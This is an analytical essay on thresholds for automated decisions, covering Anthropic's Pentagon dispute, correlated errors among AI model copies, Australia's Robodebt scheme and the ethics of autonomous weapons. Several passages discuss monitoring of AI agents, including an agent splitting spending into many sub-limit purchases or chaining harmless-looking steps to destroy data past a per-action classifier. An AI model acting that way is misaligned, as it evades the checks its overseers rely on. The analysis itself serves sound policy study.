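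The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited gets weaker with every new model. Anthropic's policy accepts this argument while the risk is only plausible, but later expects more evidence about monitoring and the models' tendencies. METR's review suggests that this evidence is not ready. Jurkovic and colleagues, who wrote the review, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe it as a relatively lightweight exercise. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

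### What Anthropic refused the Pentagon

Companies also restrict what customers may do with a model after release. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the military used Claude on classified networks. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

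In a statement on 26 February, Amodei said Anthropic already allowed uses including intelligence analysis, operational planning, simulation and cyber operations, and he supported partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine. Anthropic's policy allowed Claude to help plan a strike that killed hundreds of people, but not to power a weapon that selected and engaged targets with no person involved.

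Anthropic had different reasons for the two refusals. It objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, as incompatible with democratic values. Amodei argued that the law had not kept up, because the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a profile of almost anyone. Better models would strengthen this objection.

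Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly about present reliability. Amodei wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's AI systems were not reliable enough to power them and that proper oversight did not yet exist. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability. This limit therefore resembles a capability threshold in reverse, since it could end once the model becomes good enough. Anthropic did not say how reliable a model would have to be or who would decide.

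### "Any lawful use" and OpenAI's terms

The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. This argument has some merit, because voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's management, and commanders can't plan an operation around software whose maker may object partway through. But any buyer can turn down a product whose terms it dislikes, and a company has no general duty to sell for every legal purpose.

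The two sides were also further apart on weapons than the Pentagon's answer suggested. Under Directive 3000.09, US policy does not ban autonomous weapons, and senior officials can approve one that selects and attacks people. "Any lawful use" would cover such a weapon, which Anthropic's limit would rule out.

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. It listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language it published allowed all lawful purposes, but ruled out independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Where none of these requires human control, the clause doesn't forbid the use.

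OpenAI's other protections were to run the models only in the cloud, not on weapons themselves, to keep its own safety systems in place, and to have cleared staff involved. It also said the contract referred to the laws and policies as they stood at the time, so a looser directive would not automatically loosen the contract. That became relevant in June, when Trump ordered a new version of the directive. After criticism, OpenAI added wording in March against intentional domestic surveillance of US persons. OpenAI's terms rely mainly on the government's rules and on technical control, while Anthropic wanted a prohibition of its own in the contract.

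### Where the dispute stands

On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. That label can keep a supplier out of other firms' defence work, and is a much harsher response than letting a contract lapse.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation made under the other law while it considered the case. Neither ruling was final, and it is unclear whether the courts or a settlement have since ended the dispute. Amodei was still defending the company's position in October,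 when the dispute appeared on a list of choices Anthropic had made for safety that lost it business.

Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, also has a clause on ending contracts. Even without such a clause, a restriction in a supplier's terms is easy to get around, because the customer can switch to a competitor with looser terms. Anthropic kept its limit on autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon had another supplier within hours. The limit still applies to Claude, but it is little guide to what the military may do with other models.

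## Harm that adds up below the threshold

Most of the thresholds described so far apply to a single act, decision or model. Even if such a threshold stays fixed, the total harm it allows can grow as the number of acts grows. Aggregate harm is the total harm from many acts that each fall below the severity threshold.

The expected total loss is N × p × s, where N is the number of acts, p is the chance that an act goes wrong, and s is the loss when it does. A threshold for single acts tests only s, or at best p × s.

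Suppose a company's software makes ten million small corrections to customers' bills every day. It gets one in 10,000 wrong, and each mistake costs a customer €50. That makes 1,000 errors and €50,000 in losses a day, or about €18 million a year. A rule that exempts any correction with a possible loss under €100 exempts all of these corrections, and if the company doubles its customers, the harm doubles too. The software could still be worthwhile, since a benefit of just one cent per correction would total €100,000 a day, twice the loss. But the rule assesses each correction separately, so nobody applying it has to compare the total benefit with the total loss.

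An Australian government paper, quoted in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025), says that a risk-based approach lets low-risk AI "operate freely". That may be fine for each act, but it sets no limit on the number of acts. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) makes the related criticism that such rules treat risk as an attribute of a system and its effects as fairly local.

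### Errors that happen together

The worst day is hard to predict from an average of 1,000 errors a day. If the errors are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of √(Np(1−p)), or about 32. Nearly every day then has between 900 and 1,100 errors, so the company can budget for refunds.

Now suppose that a single flaw makes every correction fail on one day in 10,000. The average is still 1,000 errors a day, but the standard deviation is N√(p(1−p)), or about 100,000. Typically nothing goes wrong for 27 years, and then all ten million corrections fail on the same day and customers lose €500 million.

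Real systems fall in between, but even a little correlation matters when N is large. If the errors in any two corrections have a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation is about 10,000.

Copies of one AI model are closer to the single-flaw case than separate clerks are. Clerks make mistakes for different reasons. One may be tired, another may have misread the manual, and a third may be too suspicious after seeing a fraud the day before. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites similar patterns among doctors, whose errors are associated with burnout and fatigue and who give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently. Copies of a model have the same training and often the same instructions, so an input that confuses one will probably confuse the rest. An update can also introduce a new fault in all of them at once.

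Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how correlated the errors of copies of a model are when they bet on the answers to questions. The correlation was about 0.7, so ten copies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty were hardly better. The models were small and the questions concerned common misconceptions, which may exaggerate the effect.

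Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Begin and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.4 between different model families. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found 0.77 between older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecasting real events, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so progress may reduce p while making the remaining errors more correlated.

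Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that how correlated models appear in these figures depends on which models and questions are chosen, and on what one would expect from independent models. For example, if some questions are hard, independent models will also tend to fail on the same ones.

Errors made by people working separately are not fully independent either. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers each wrote a program from the same specification, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance predicts. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the test with AI agents. At least two of the 48 programs failed on each of 429 inputs, and about 115 such inputs would be expected if the failures were independent. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and clerks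 who share an ambiguous manual would have the same trouble.

Correlation can also concentrate harm on the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, the share was about 20%. Some of those applicants were probably a poor match for the job, so not every rejection was necessarily a mistake. But 20 rejections for the same mistaken reason can keep someone out of a line of work, even if each one is a minor setback on its own.

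### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how software can cause harm by repeating one flaw. Welfare payments depend on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax data the government used often gave only a yearly total. The software spread that total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the averaged income was higher and the person could not explain the difference, the government demanded money back.

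Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income for the other 13 fortnights while on benefits. Averaging the year's income gives A$500 a fortnight. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a made-up rule, simpler than the real ones), the software would calculate an overpayment of A$200 for each of the 13 fortnights. The person would get a bill for A$2,600 despite owing nothing. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains that this problem should have been obvious, because many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work.

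A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Its overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes how N grew. Officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, the employer. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week, about 50 times the earlier rate, and people had to disprove the figures themselves. They might need payslips from five years earlier, though the department's website had told them to keep them for six months. In the pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact. When someone didn't reply, the software used the average.

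According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

An official looking at a single file would have seen an ordinary dispute about money. The first letter asked the person to check some income details online. Any debt that followed was usually in the thousands of dollars, and the department could recalculate or refund it.

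The loss per error was also larger than the money involved. The court's 2026 judgment referred to many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt. A threshold based on the typical case would have missed both these deaths and the total loss.

The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, but the proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging. The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme in early 2017, when its unfairness and probable illegality became apparent. The scheme continued for almost three more years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading another department while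 the cabinet proposal was being prepared, and the other by misleading the Ombudsman's investigation of the scheme.

Robodebt is imperfect evidence about severity-tiered exemptions because it didn't rely on an exemption for minor harm, and some of the damage came from concealment. It is better evidence about the effects of automating a bad rule. It also shows that harm can add up without machine discretion, since the software only applied a formula.

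### Harmless steps in a harmful sequence

Robodebt also harmed people through a series of routine steps. The software matched two sets of records and the department sent a letter. If nobody answered, the software averaged the income, and a debt followed, often with a 10% penalty. The department then took money from benefits or tax refunds, or sent in debt collectors. Each step seemed to follow from the one before, but nobody had to establish at any point that the person had been overpaid.

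An AI agent could do harm through a series of actions that each fall below the threshold. An agent that deletes a backup and then overwrites the original file destroys the data, though either action alone would have left a copy. An agent that may spend up to €100 per purchase without asking can spend €4,950 by making 50 purchases of €99.

A checker can stop such a sequence only if it has information about what has already happened. Claude Code's original classifier, which couldn't read files, might not have been able to determine whether a backup was the last good copy.

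*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) extends the point to conversations. In its hypothetical example, a person keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer may be sympathetic and plausible, but the series makes other explanations harder to consider. Li and colleagues stress that repetition can also help people learn or feel less lonely. Their firmer point is that a test that finds no unacceptable answer in a sample of outputs does not show that months of use are safe.

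### Counting people, capping volume and checking samples

Rules can take scale into account. When the European Commission decides whether to add a use to the AI Act's high-risk list, it must consider how widely the system is used and whether the harm could affect many people. The exemption that providers apply to themselves has no such requirement, so a CV converter can qualify whether it handles a hundred CVs or a million.

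A volume cap limits the number of acts, or their total value, before someone has to review them. The Robodebt settlement caps what the firm distributing the compensation can charge at A$60 million. When the firm's costs reach 80% of the current estimate, it must send the court a detailed report, and any party can then ask for a hearing. The early report gives people time to act before the money runs out.

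Suppose Australia had required new approval before a department could double the previous year's number of reviews. At 20,000 notices a week, Robodebt would have reached that limit in two weeks. But cabinet had already approved a plan for about 867,000 reviews and might have approved it again. A cap works better if the person who can lift it is independent and has seen how the first cases turned out.

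Caps are also easy to avoid when many companies use the same model. If 100 firms each make 100,000 bill corrections a day, every firm might be under its cap while one flaw affects all ten million corrections. A regulator would have to count by model as well as by firm. Even that may not be enough, because counting providers or model families can overstate how differently models behave, according to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026).

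A sampling audit, which checks a random selection of exempt acts, works very well for common errors. If one debt in five is wrong, checking 14 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one. If only one act in 10,000 is wrong, an auditor needs to check about 30,000 for the same chance, which takes 1,000 hours at two minutes each. Sampling is therefore a good defence against a flaw like Robodebt's, which affected a large share of cases for years, but a flaw that ruins every act on a single day can do its damage before the audit finds it, unless checks are frequent enough to stop the software within hours.

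The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. It also wanted independent experts to have access to the rules and algorithms. A later failure supports checking what software actually does. A 2022 law required a human to consider a jobseeker's circumstances before payments stopped, but Michael West Media's *Shadows of robodebt as welfare unlawfully cancelled* (2025) reports that a government system automatically ended payments for 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. An auditor who looked for the official's decision in a few of those files would probably have found the fault.

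Audits also need someone who will act on them. Tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging while Robodebt was running, and the government carried on.

### Comparison with human decisions

If clerks handled the ten million bill corrections instead and got one in 100 wrong, customers would lose €5 million a day, a hundred times as much as with the software. Replacing the software with people would then increase the total harm, even if the clerks' errors were independent of one another.

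People can also apply a bad rule faithfully. In 2015 the Australian department ran a manual version of Robodebt, which still relied on the tax data to raise a debt when someone didn't respond. The officers slowed the process but did not fix the method. A clerk can handle only a limited number of files a day, which keeps N low and gives complaints time to arrive. Software removes that limit, so a cap on N may have to replace it.

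A shared flaw is at least easier to correct. Once the Australian government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could cancel the affected debts together. If thousands of officers had each made different mistakes, someone would have had to reopen every file.

Checking every notice by hand may cost more than it saves, but checking the formula costs about the same for ten people as for 433,000. A regulator can therefore exempt each small act from human approval but still require an independent review of the formula before the software starts, and again whenever the volume rises sharply.

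## Whether allowing minor acts concedes the principle

A government that lets a machine jam radars on its own, but not shoot people, may seem to have given up its objection to machines making decisions. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. The rule lets a machine choose for itself in minor cases.
2. Anyone who accepts the rule therefore accepts that machine choice is not wrong in itself.
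3. If machine choice is not wrong in itself, it can be wrong only because of how much harm it may do.
4. Any limit that remains is therefore a matter of degree, and no principle stands in the way of moving it.

Most objectors make a narrow claim, for instance that machines must not decide whom to kill, and accepting a radar jammer doesn't contradict it. Accepting one would contradict the claim that machines must never decide anything, but hardly anyone says that. A judge who lets a clerk choose the date of a hearing has not conceded that the clerk may choose the verdict. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, measures principled opposition partly by asking people whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Someone could strongly agree with that and have no view about jammers.

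Allowing a machine to perform a trivial act gives little reason to allow the gravest ones. The inference is much stronger in the other direction, since permission for the gravest act usually covers lesser ones. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, asks why machines should not take almost any other decision if they may use deadly force against people. Whether an exemption for minor acts concedes the principle therefore depends on why its supporters want a limit.

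### If the objection is unreliability

Heyns, a human rights lawyer and former UN investigator of unlawful killings, separates two questions about autonomous weapons, "can they do it?" and "should they do it?" Someone who asks only the first has what he calls a pragmatic objection. That person thinks machines should act wherever they do the job well enough, and sees an exemption for minor acts as covering the jobs they already do well enough.

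Such a limit should move with the software's error rate. Suppose a company will accept an expected loss of up to 10 cents on each act that nobody reviews. If its software gets one act in 1,000 wrong, the company can exempt acts that might cost up to €100. If the error rate falls to one in 10,000, the same policy exempts acts that might cost up to €1,000. Raising the limit would then be consistent with the original reason for it, and so would lowering it if the company moved the software to an unfamiliar system where it made more mistakes. Anthropic's refusal to let Claude power fully autonomous weapons also rests mainly on concerns about reliability.

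Supporters of an exemption based on reliability should admit that it sets a precedent, because they have agreed that a good enough machine may do more. But this doesn't commit them to the view that success at one task proves competence at another. A gun's reliability in hitting incoming missiles is no evidence that software can tell a fighter from a hunter with a rifle.

People can also disagree about what "good enough" means. Heyns would scrutinize autonomous weapons more closely than the average soldier, partly because courts and commanders tend to be lenient with soldiers who make mistakes. A government that only requires machines to match soldiers would permit them much sooner, though it and Heyns accept the same kind of argument.

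### If the objection is dignity

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that nobody may delegate the decision to use lethal force to an automated process, however accurate it is. An officer can pass authority to a subordinate because the subordinate, unlike a machine, is a responsible person. If software judges targets better than soldiers do, Asaro would use it to advise them.

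Heyns adds that a fully autonomous weapon treats the person it attacks as an object to destroy, and leaves not even a remote chance that someone on the other side will show mercy. Human Rights Watch similarly objects that algorithms reduce people to data points.

A soldier under artillery fire can't appeal to anyone's mercy either, and Heyns admits that targets often have no real chance to. But he argues that people sometimes hold back even when the law would let them kill, and that autonomous weapons would remove this second barrier to killing. That is a fair point about war as a whole, but less convincing for a missile fired at a target beyond the horizon. Heyns also accepts that his position may lead to deaths, and compares it to banning torture even where torture might prevent them.

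The dignity objection is compatible with exempting a radar jammer, because Heyns limits it to force against people. It is harder to reconcile with an exemption for all materiel targets, since a tank usually has a crew. Heyns thinks incidental victims suffer the same indignity as intended ones, perhaps more clearly. Someone who relies on dignity should therefore object to an autonomous missile that attacks crewed tanks, though the Red Cross would allow it within limits. They could consistently accept an exemption for empty equipment.

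A stun drone that chooses its own targets also treats people as objects, although it is meant to leave them alive. Asaro's duty concerns lethal force, so it doesn't clearly cover the drone. Heyns makes a broader claim, which doesn't require that anyone die. In a passage quoted in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018), he says that using unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement violates the dignity of "those against whom the force is used". *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* likewise notes that arguments for a ban are generally not limited to lethal weapons.

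Heyns also warned in 2014 that officials may rely on the words "less lethal" and then fail to assess whether the force is excessive (Common Dreams, 2014). On his view of policing, exempting stun drones would concede a good deal, since it would accept the treatment he objects to on the grounds that the injury is smaller.

Asaro and Heyns can both oppose autonomous killing without opposing automated loan decisions. Asaro suggests that similar arguments might apply when software overrides other human rights, and his examples include eviction, foreclosure and denial of healthcare. He doesn't list refused loans, which are probably outside his argument because nobody has a human right to a loan and a private bank is not an agent of the state, whereas foreclosure takes away a home the person already has. Heyns notes that algorithms already help decide on credit, taxes and benefits. He doesn't call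 for a person in every such case, but he would require human deliberation where lives "or other grave consequences" are at stake.

### If the objection is accountability

The philosopher Robert Sparrow is associated with the worry that nobody could fairly be blamed for what an autonomous weapon does. As Asaro describes the problem, the weapon may have no identifiable operator, or it may behave too unpredictably for the operator to be fairly blamed. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanization* (2023) adds that whoever activates such a weapon doesn't know exactly whom or what it will strike, or when.

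The law often already has an adequate remedy for minor acts. If software wrongly refuses a loan, the bank can reverse the decision and pay compensation, and the applicant doesn't need to show that anyone was guilty. Compensation is not enough after a massacre, because a war crimes court needs someone who intended the killing or was at least reckless about it, and a robot can't go to prison. Exempting acts that money can put right therefore doesn't weaken the accountability objection.

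Unlike the dignity objection, this one could weaken if the law changed. A statute might make the commander who launches an autonomous weapon answerable for everything it does, although a commander who could not have foreseen the result might reasonably call that unfair. Heyns treats such reform as part of the pragmatic debate, but he also thinks responsibility requires some real control. On that view, a new law can assign blame only to someone who had a chance to influence what happened.

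### If the claim to a human decision grows with the stakes

A fourth possible ground is that everyone has some claim to have a person consider their case, and the claim gets stronger the more they stand to lose. A parking fine might not justify an official's time, but a prison sentence would. On this view, a rule that lets software decide small cases applies the principle rather than conceding it. The limit is a matter of degree, as the concession argument says, but it is still based on a principle.

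The best-known article on the subject, *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020), does not take this view. Huq considers four justifications for such a right: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for reasoned and individual decisions, and harm to third parties. He finds that none supports a general right. He would instead limit automation according to what the technology can do, and give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". His argument leaves open a narrower right for the gravest cases, but he does not propose one.

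Two examples from his article show why the question is hard. In Arkansas, Catherine Taylor was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and the error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. In Flint, Michigan, the city stopped using an effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes after pressure from residents, and the people who made the decisions instead found far fewer of them.

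The stakes were high in both places. This is a problem for the view that high stakes call for a human, because high stakes also make accuracy more important. Suppose software wrongly refuses housing to 2 applicants in 100, and officials wrongly refuse 5. If officials took over 10,000 decisions from the software, every applicant would get a human decision, but 300 more people would be wrongly refused. Some applicants might accept that risk in return for a hearing, but it is hard to argue that the change would benefit the additional 300.

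Having a person review the machine's result may give people both accuracy and a hearing. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a judge may use a risk score, but not as the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely stay in the community. But review works only if the judge sometimes departs from the score for good reasons. Asaro points out that a badly trained person who approves targets from a list under time pressure may be no better than an automaton.

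Huq also suggests that claims to a human decision are better understood as claims about when people get involved, since people already design the software and choose its data. An applicant who asks for a human decision usually wants someone to look at the case after the facts are known. A right of appeal could provide that and cost much less than having a person decide every case, though it would help only those who appealed.

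The choice of threshold needs its own defence, because people who agree that the claim grows with the stakes can still disagree about whether it becomes decisive at a €500 fine or a €5,000 one. The answer depends on what human review costs, how much it improves decisions and how strongly people want it. Shany (2023) finds that advocates of new human rights have in practice justified them by moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. Political support can change, and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may eventually give way to calls for decisions by AI. If it does, a threshold based on that preference should rise, but one based on a person's need for a hearing might not.

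### Whether the machine chooses anything

Machines often act without exercising discretion, and in those cases the concession argument doesn't apply, because it assumes that the machine chooses. A program that orders school applications by birth year follows a rule that settles every case. Letting it run concedes only that machines may carry out decisions, which people already accepted when they first used calculators. Germany's section 35a uses the distinction between carrying out a decision and exercising discretion as its test for full automation.

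*Robots and respect*, by Sparrow, notes that the meaning of "autonomy" varies widely. On a minimal definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can do something significant without direct human oversight. On the strongest, it would have to be a moral agent with free will. The argument that allowing minor acts concedes the principle is easiest to make by starting with the minimal sense and ending with a stronger one. A gun that works like a thermostat is autonomous in the minimal sense, but accepting it doesn't mean accepting that machines may exercise moral judgement.

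Heyns shows how a person can make the difficult judgement before the machine acts. If a commander sends an autonomous weapon into an area without civilians, the commander has already distinguished civilians from fighters. The weapon's success there would be no evidence that it can make that distinction itself. The exemption depends on the setting, and it would no longer be justified in a city, even for the same weapon running the same software.

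Asaro contrasts chess, where the rules settle what each piece may do, with the law of war, where someone has to interpret terms like "direct participation in hostilities". He wrote in 2012 that autonomous systems followed almost entirely fixed instructions, but that no longer describes AI agents well. Claude Code, for example, has to interpret a request to "clean up old branches". Allowing it to do this without checking with the user concedes more discretion than allowing an automated ship's gun does, though a mistake with branches is far less serious.

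However, the lack of discretion doesn't make every automated act acceptable. Heyns compares autonomous weapons with a mandatory death penalty, under which a legislature decides in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die. He objects that nobody considers the individual case. That objection applies more strongly to a weapon that rigidly follows a fixed rule than to one that can weigh the circumstances. The fact that a machine only follows rules is therefore a poor defence of an automatic killing, even though it is a good defence of an automatic broadcasting fee.

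### The problem of vagueness

Even a principled limit may have no precise cutoff. If software is allowed to decide a claim worth €100, forbidding it to decide one worth €101 seems arbitrary. Applying the same reasoning to each additional euro eventually allows the software to decide a claim worth €1 million.

Philosophers call this a sorites argument, after the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain from a heap never seems to stop it from being a heap, yet eventually no heap is left. The mistake is to infer from the lack of a clear boundary that the two ends are alike. Nobody can name the second at which day becomes night, but noon and midnight are still different. One explanation is that each step in the argument is slightly wrong. If each of 1,000 steps falls short of the truth by a thousandth, the shortfalls can add up to a conclusion that is completely false.

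Asaro discusses a version of this in the debate about weapons. He criticises the legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who opposed a ban on autonomous weapons in 2012, for assuming that the weapons would develop gradually. On his reading, they expected the final result to be legitimate because each small step towards it would seem acceptable. He calls this an inversion of the slippery slope argument, since the same steps could also be a reason to stop before an unacceptable end.

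His own stopping point is that a person must be meaningfully involved in each decision to use lethal force. That is a real principle, but "meaningfully" and "lethal" are both vague. Heyns thinks a person could have meaningful control just by programming the weapon and having a real opportunity to override it, and he admits that the concept remains very uncertain. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that whether even a household hammer is lethal depends on its use. It recommends speaking of weapons designed to be lethal or less lethal, since designers can't generally guarantee that a weapon won't kill.

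Lawmakers deal with vagueness by choosing a point. A voting age of 18 is partly arbitrary, because 17 or 19 would also be defensible, though 3 would not. Similarly, the people who set a threshold for automated decisions need to show that it is within a reasonable range, not that €100 differs in kind from €101. Anyone who wants to move the threshold needs to show the same for the new one. The arbitrariness of the current threshold is not a reason to raise it, because it would be an equally good reason to lower it.

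### Defensive weapons as a precedent

Governments and their supporters cite existing weapons to argue against new restrictions. In *The U.S. Should Oppose the U.N.’s Attempt to Ban Autonomous Weapons*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Groves (2015) gives the Navy's Phalanx anti-missile gun as an example of a weapon already in use that may count as autonomous.

The fullest official version of this argument is in a 2024 US submission to the UN Secretary-General. The United States explained that it intended its definition of an autonomous weapon to describe systems like Phalanx and AEGIS, a ship-based air defence system, which militaries had used "for decades without controversy". It argued that this practice confirms that the law of war does not prohibit weapons that select and engage targets. It also expected that as engineers improve autonomous functions, they will be more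 appropriate than manual control in more situations.

These are two separate arguments, and the legal one is sound but limited. If states have openly used such weapons for decades, it is hard to argue that existing law bans every weapon that selects a target. But the practice does not show that a weapon may select people, let alone that states would be wrong to write a new rule. The forecast about future uses depends on reliability, so it does not address objections based on dignity.

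Eight years earlier, however, the American delegation had said in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016) that defensive systems such as Patriot and AEGIS "are not 'lethal autonomous weapons'" and that the talks were about future weapons. This doesn't strictly contradict the later statement, which concerns autonomous weapons in general rather than *lethal* ones. But if the talks don't cover Patriot and AEGIS, the record of those systems is weak evidence about the weapons the talks do cover.

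The American statement at the *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2015) made the narrower case that autonomy is beneficial where nobody is considering lethal force, such as in defence against unmanned weapons. Most supporters of a ban could agree with that without conceding anything.

They usually reply to the precedent that defensive systems shoot at objects in narrow settings. A missile flying towards a ship at high speed is easy to recognise, and civilians are seldom nearby. Asaro suggested that states could debate whether a treaty should exempt anti-missile defences and similar borderline cases, while still establishing that automated lethal decisions are illegitimate. Whether to include existing defensive systems has remained controversial in the UN talks, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

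The reply works well for Phalanx firing at a missile, but less well for the other systems on the American list. Patriot can also shoot down crewed aircraft, and in 2003 Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The 2024 submission also mentions homing weapons that lock on to a target after launch, and the target may be a crewed ship or vehicle. Critics who object on grounds of dignity would have to say either that some of these uses are wrong too, or that the person who launched the weapon had chosen the target specifically enough.

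The United States agrees with Asaro that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve strikes exercises little, if any, judgement. Asaro concludes that armies must give people time and information to make a real decision. The United States concludes instead that states should require human judgement over the use of force rather than human control of the weapon, and that automation can sometimes improve that judgement. At the UN talks in March 2026, its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). That wording would make Phalanx easier to cite as a precedent, because a commander can exercise judgement once, when switching the gun on.

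### Which exemptions set a precedent

An exemption supports further exemptions only where the same reason applies. The reasons used so far differ a lot in how far they reach.

| Reason for the exemption | Example | What else it would justify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The law leaves nothing to decide | An automatic broadcasting fee | Other fixed calculations, however large the sum |
| A person has already chosen | A drone sent to a marked target | Other acts that a person specifically chose |
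| No person is a target | A jammer used against an unmanned radar | Other force against empty equipment |
| Someone can undo the act | An agent's edits to project files | Other acts that are as easy to undo |
| The machine is reliable enough | A missile defence with a good test record | Any act, once a machine does it well enough |
| People are too slow or inattentive | A ship's gun; approval of an agent's commands by a classifier | Any act that comes too fast or too often for people |

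Accepting the last two reasons, reliability and speed, concedes the most because neither limits the severity of the act. Reliability at least requires someone to show that the machine performs well, whereas speed requires no such evidence and would apply to a swarm of drones attacking infantry as much as to a missile attacking a ship. The US directive limits the problem by separately requiring that the supervised defensive weapon select only materiel targets. Without that condition, its exemption for urgent attacks would be a precedent for letting machines choose people as targets.

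The draft articles on autonomous weapons that the United States and several allies proposed at the UN rely heavily on these two reasons. Under the draft, whether a combatant may lawfully rely on an autonomous function can depend on its expected performance, the alternatives and the urgency of the situation. The draft separately forbids designing weapons to target civilians, but the same three factors apply whether the target is an empty drone or an enemy soldier.

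Some exemptions come without a stated reason, such as the US directive's exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. A reader could take the reason to be that nobody is a target, that the damage is usually temporary, or that jammers work reliably. The first reason would not support exempting a drone that stuns people, the second might if the effects wore off quickly, and the third would if the drone had passed enough tests. Stating the reason in the directive would settle which of these arguments a future official could use.

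## How exemptions widen, and what holds them in place

An exemption can widen even when the government had a good reason for it, because the officials who apply it ten years later may not share that reason or even know it. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer made a similar point in 1985, writing that people fear slippery slopes because someone other than the author of a principle may have to apply it.

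Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines a slippery slope as a case where a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that other people will later take one you oppose. The second decision need not follow logically from the first. Suppose an exemption would benefit you by 10, and a later, wider one would harm you by 100. If the first exemption raises the chance of the second from 5% to 20%, it adds an expected harm of 15, which outweighs the benefit, so you should oppose it. If the chance is 20% either way, you lose nothing by supporting the first.

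The fact that an exemption could widen is weak evidence that it will. The Incidental Economist gives the example of the US government's power to tax, which in theory allows a 100% income tax. This doesn't happen because nobody in government has a reason to impose one. To show that an exemption is likely to widen, a critic has to say what would cause it to, and each cause should leave some evidence.

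### Causes of widening and the evidence they leave

A first step can make the next one easier. Volokh's example is gun registration. A government that doesn't know who owns guns would have to search every home to confiscate them, but once owners have registered, it can go to the addresses on its list, even if nobody has changed their mind about guns. If an exemption widened this way, the later step should reuse something built for the earlier one. Claude Code's auto mode fits this pattern, because Anthropic already had a working classifier when it extended the feature from one subscription plan to the others. But Anthropic called the first release a research preview, so it may have planned the wider release from the start. In that case, the first step made the later ones possible but not more likely.

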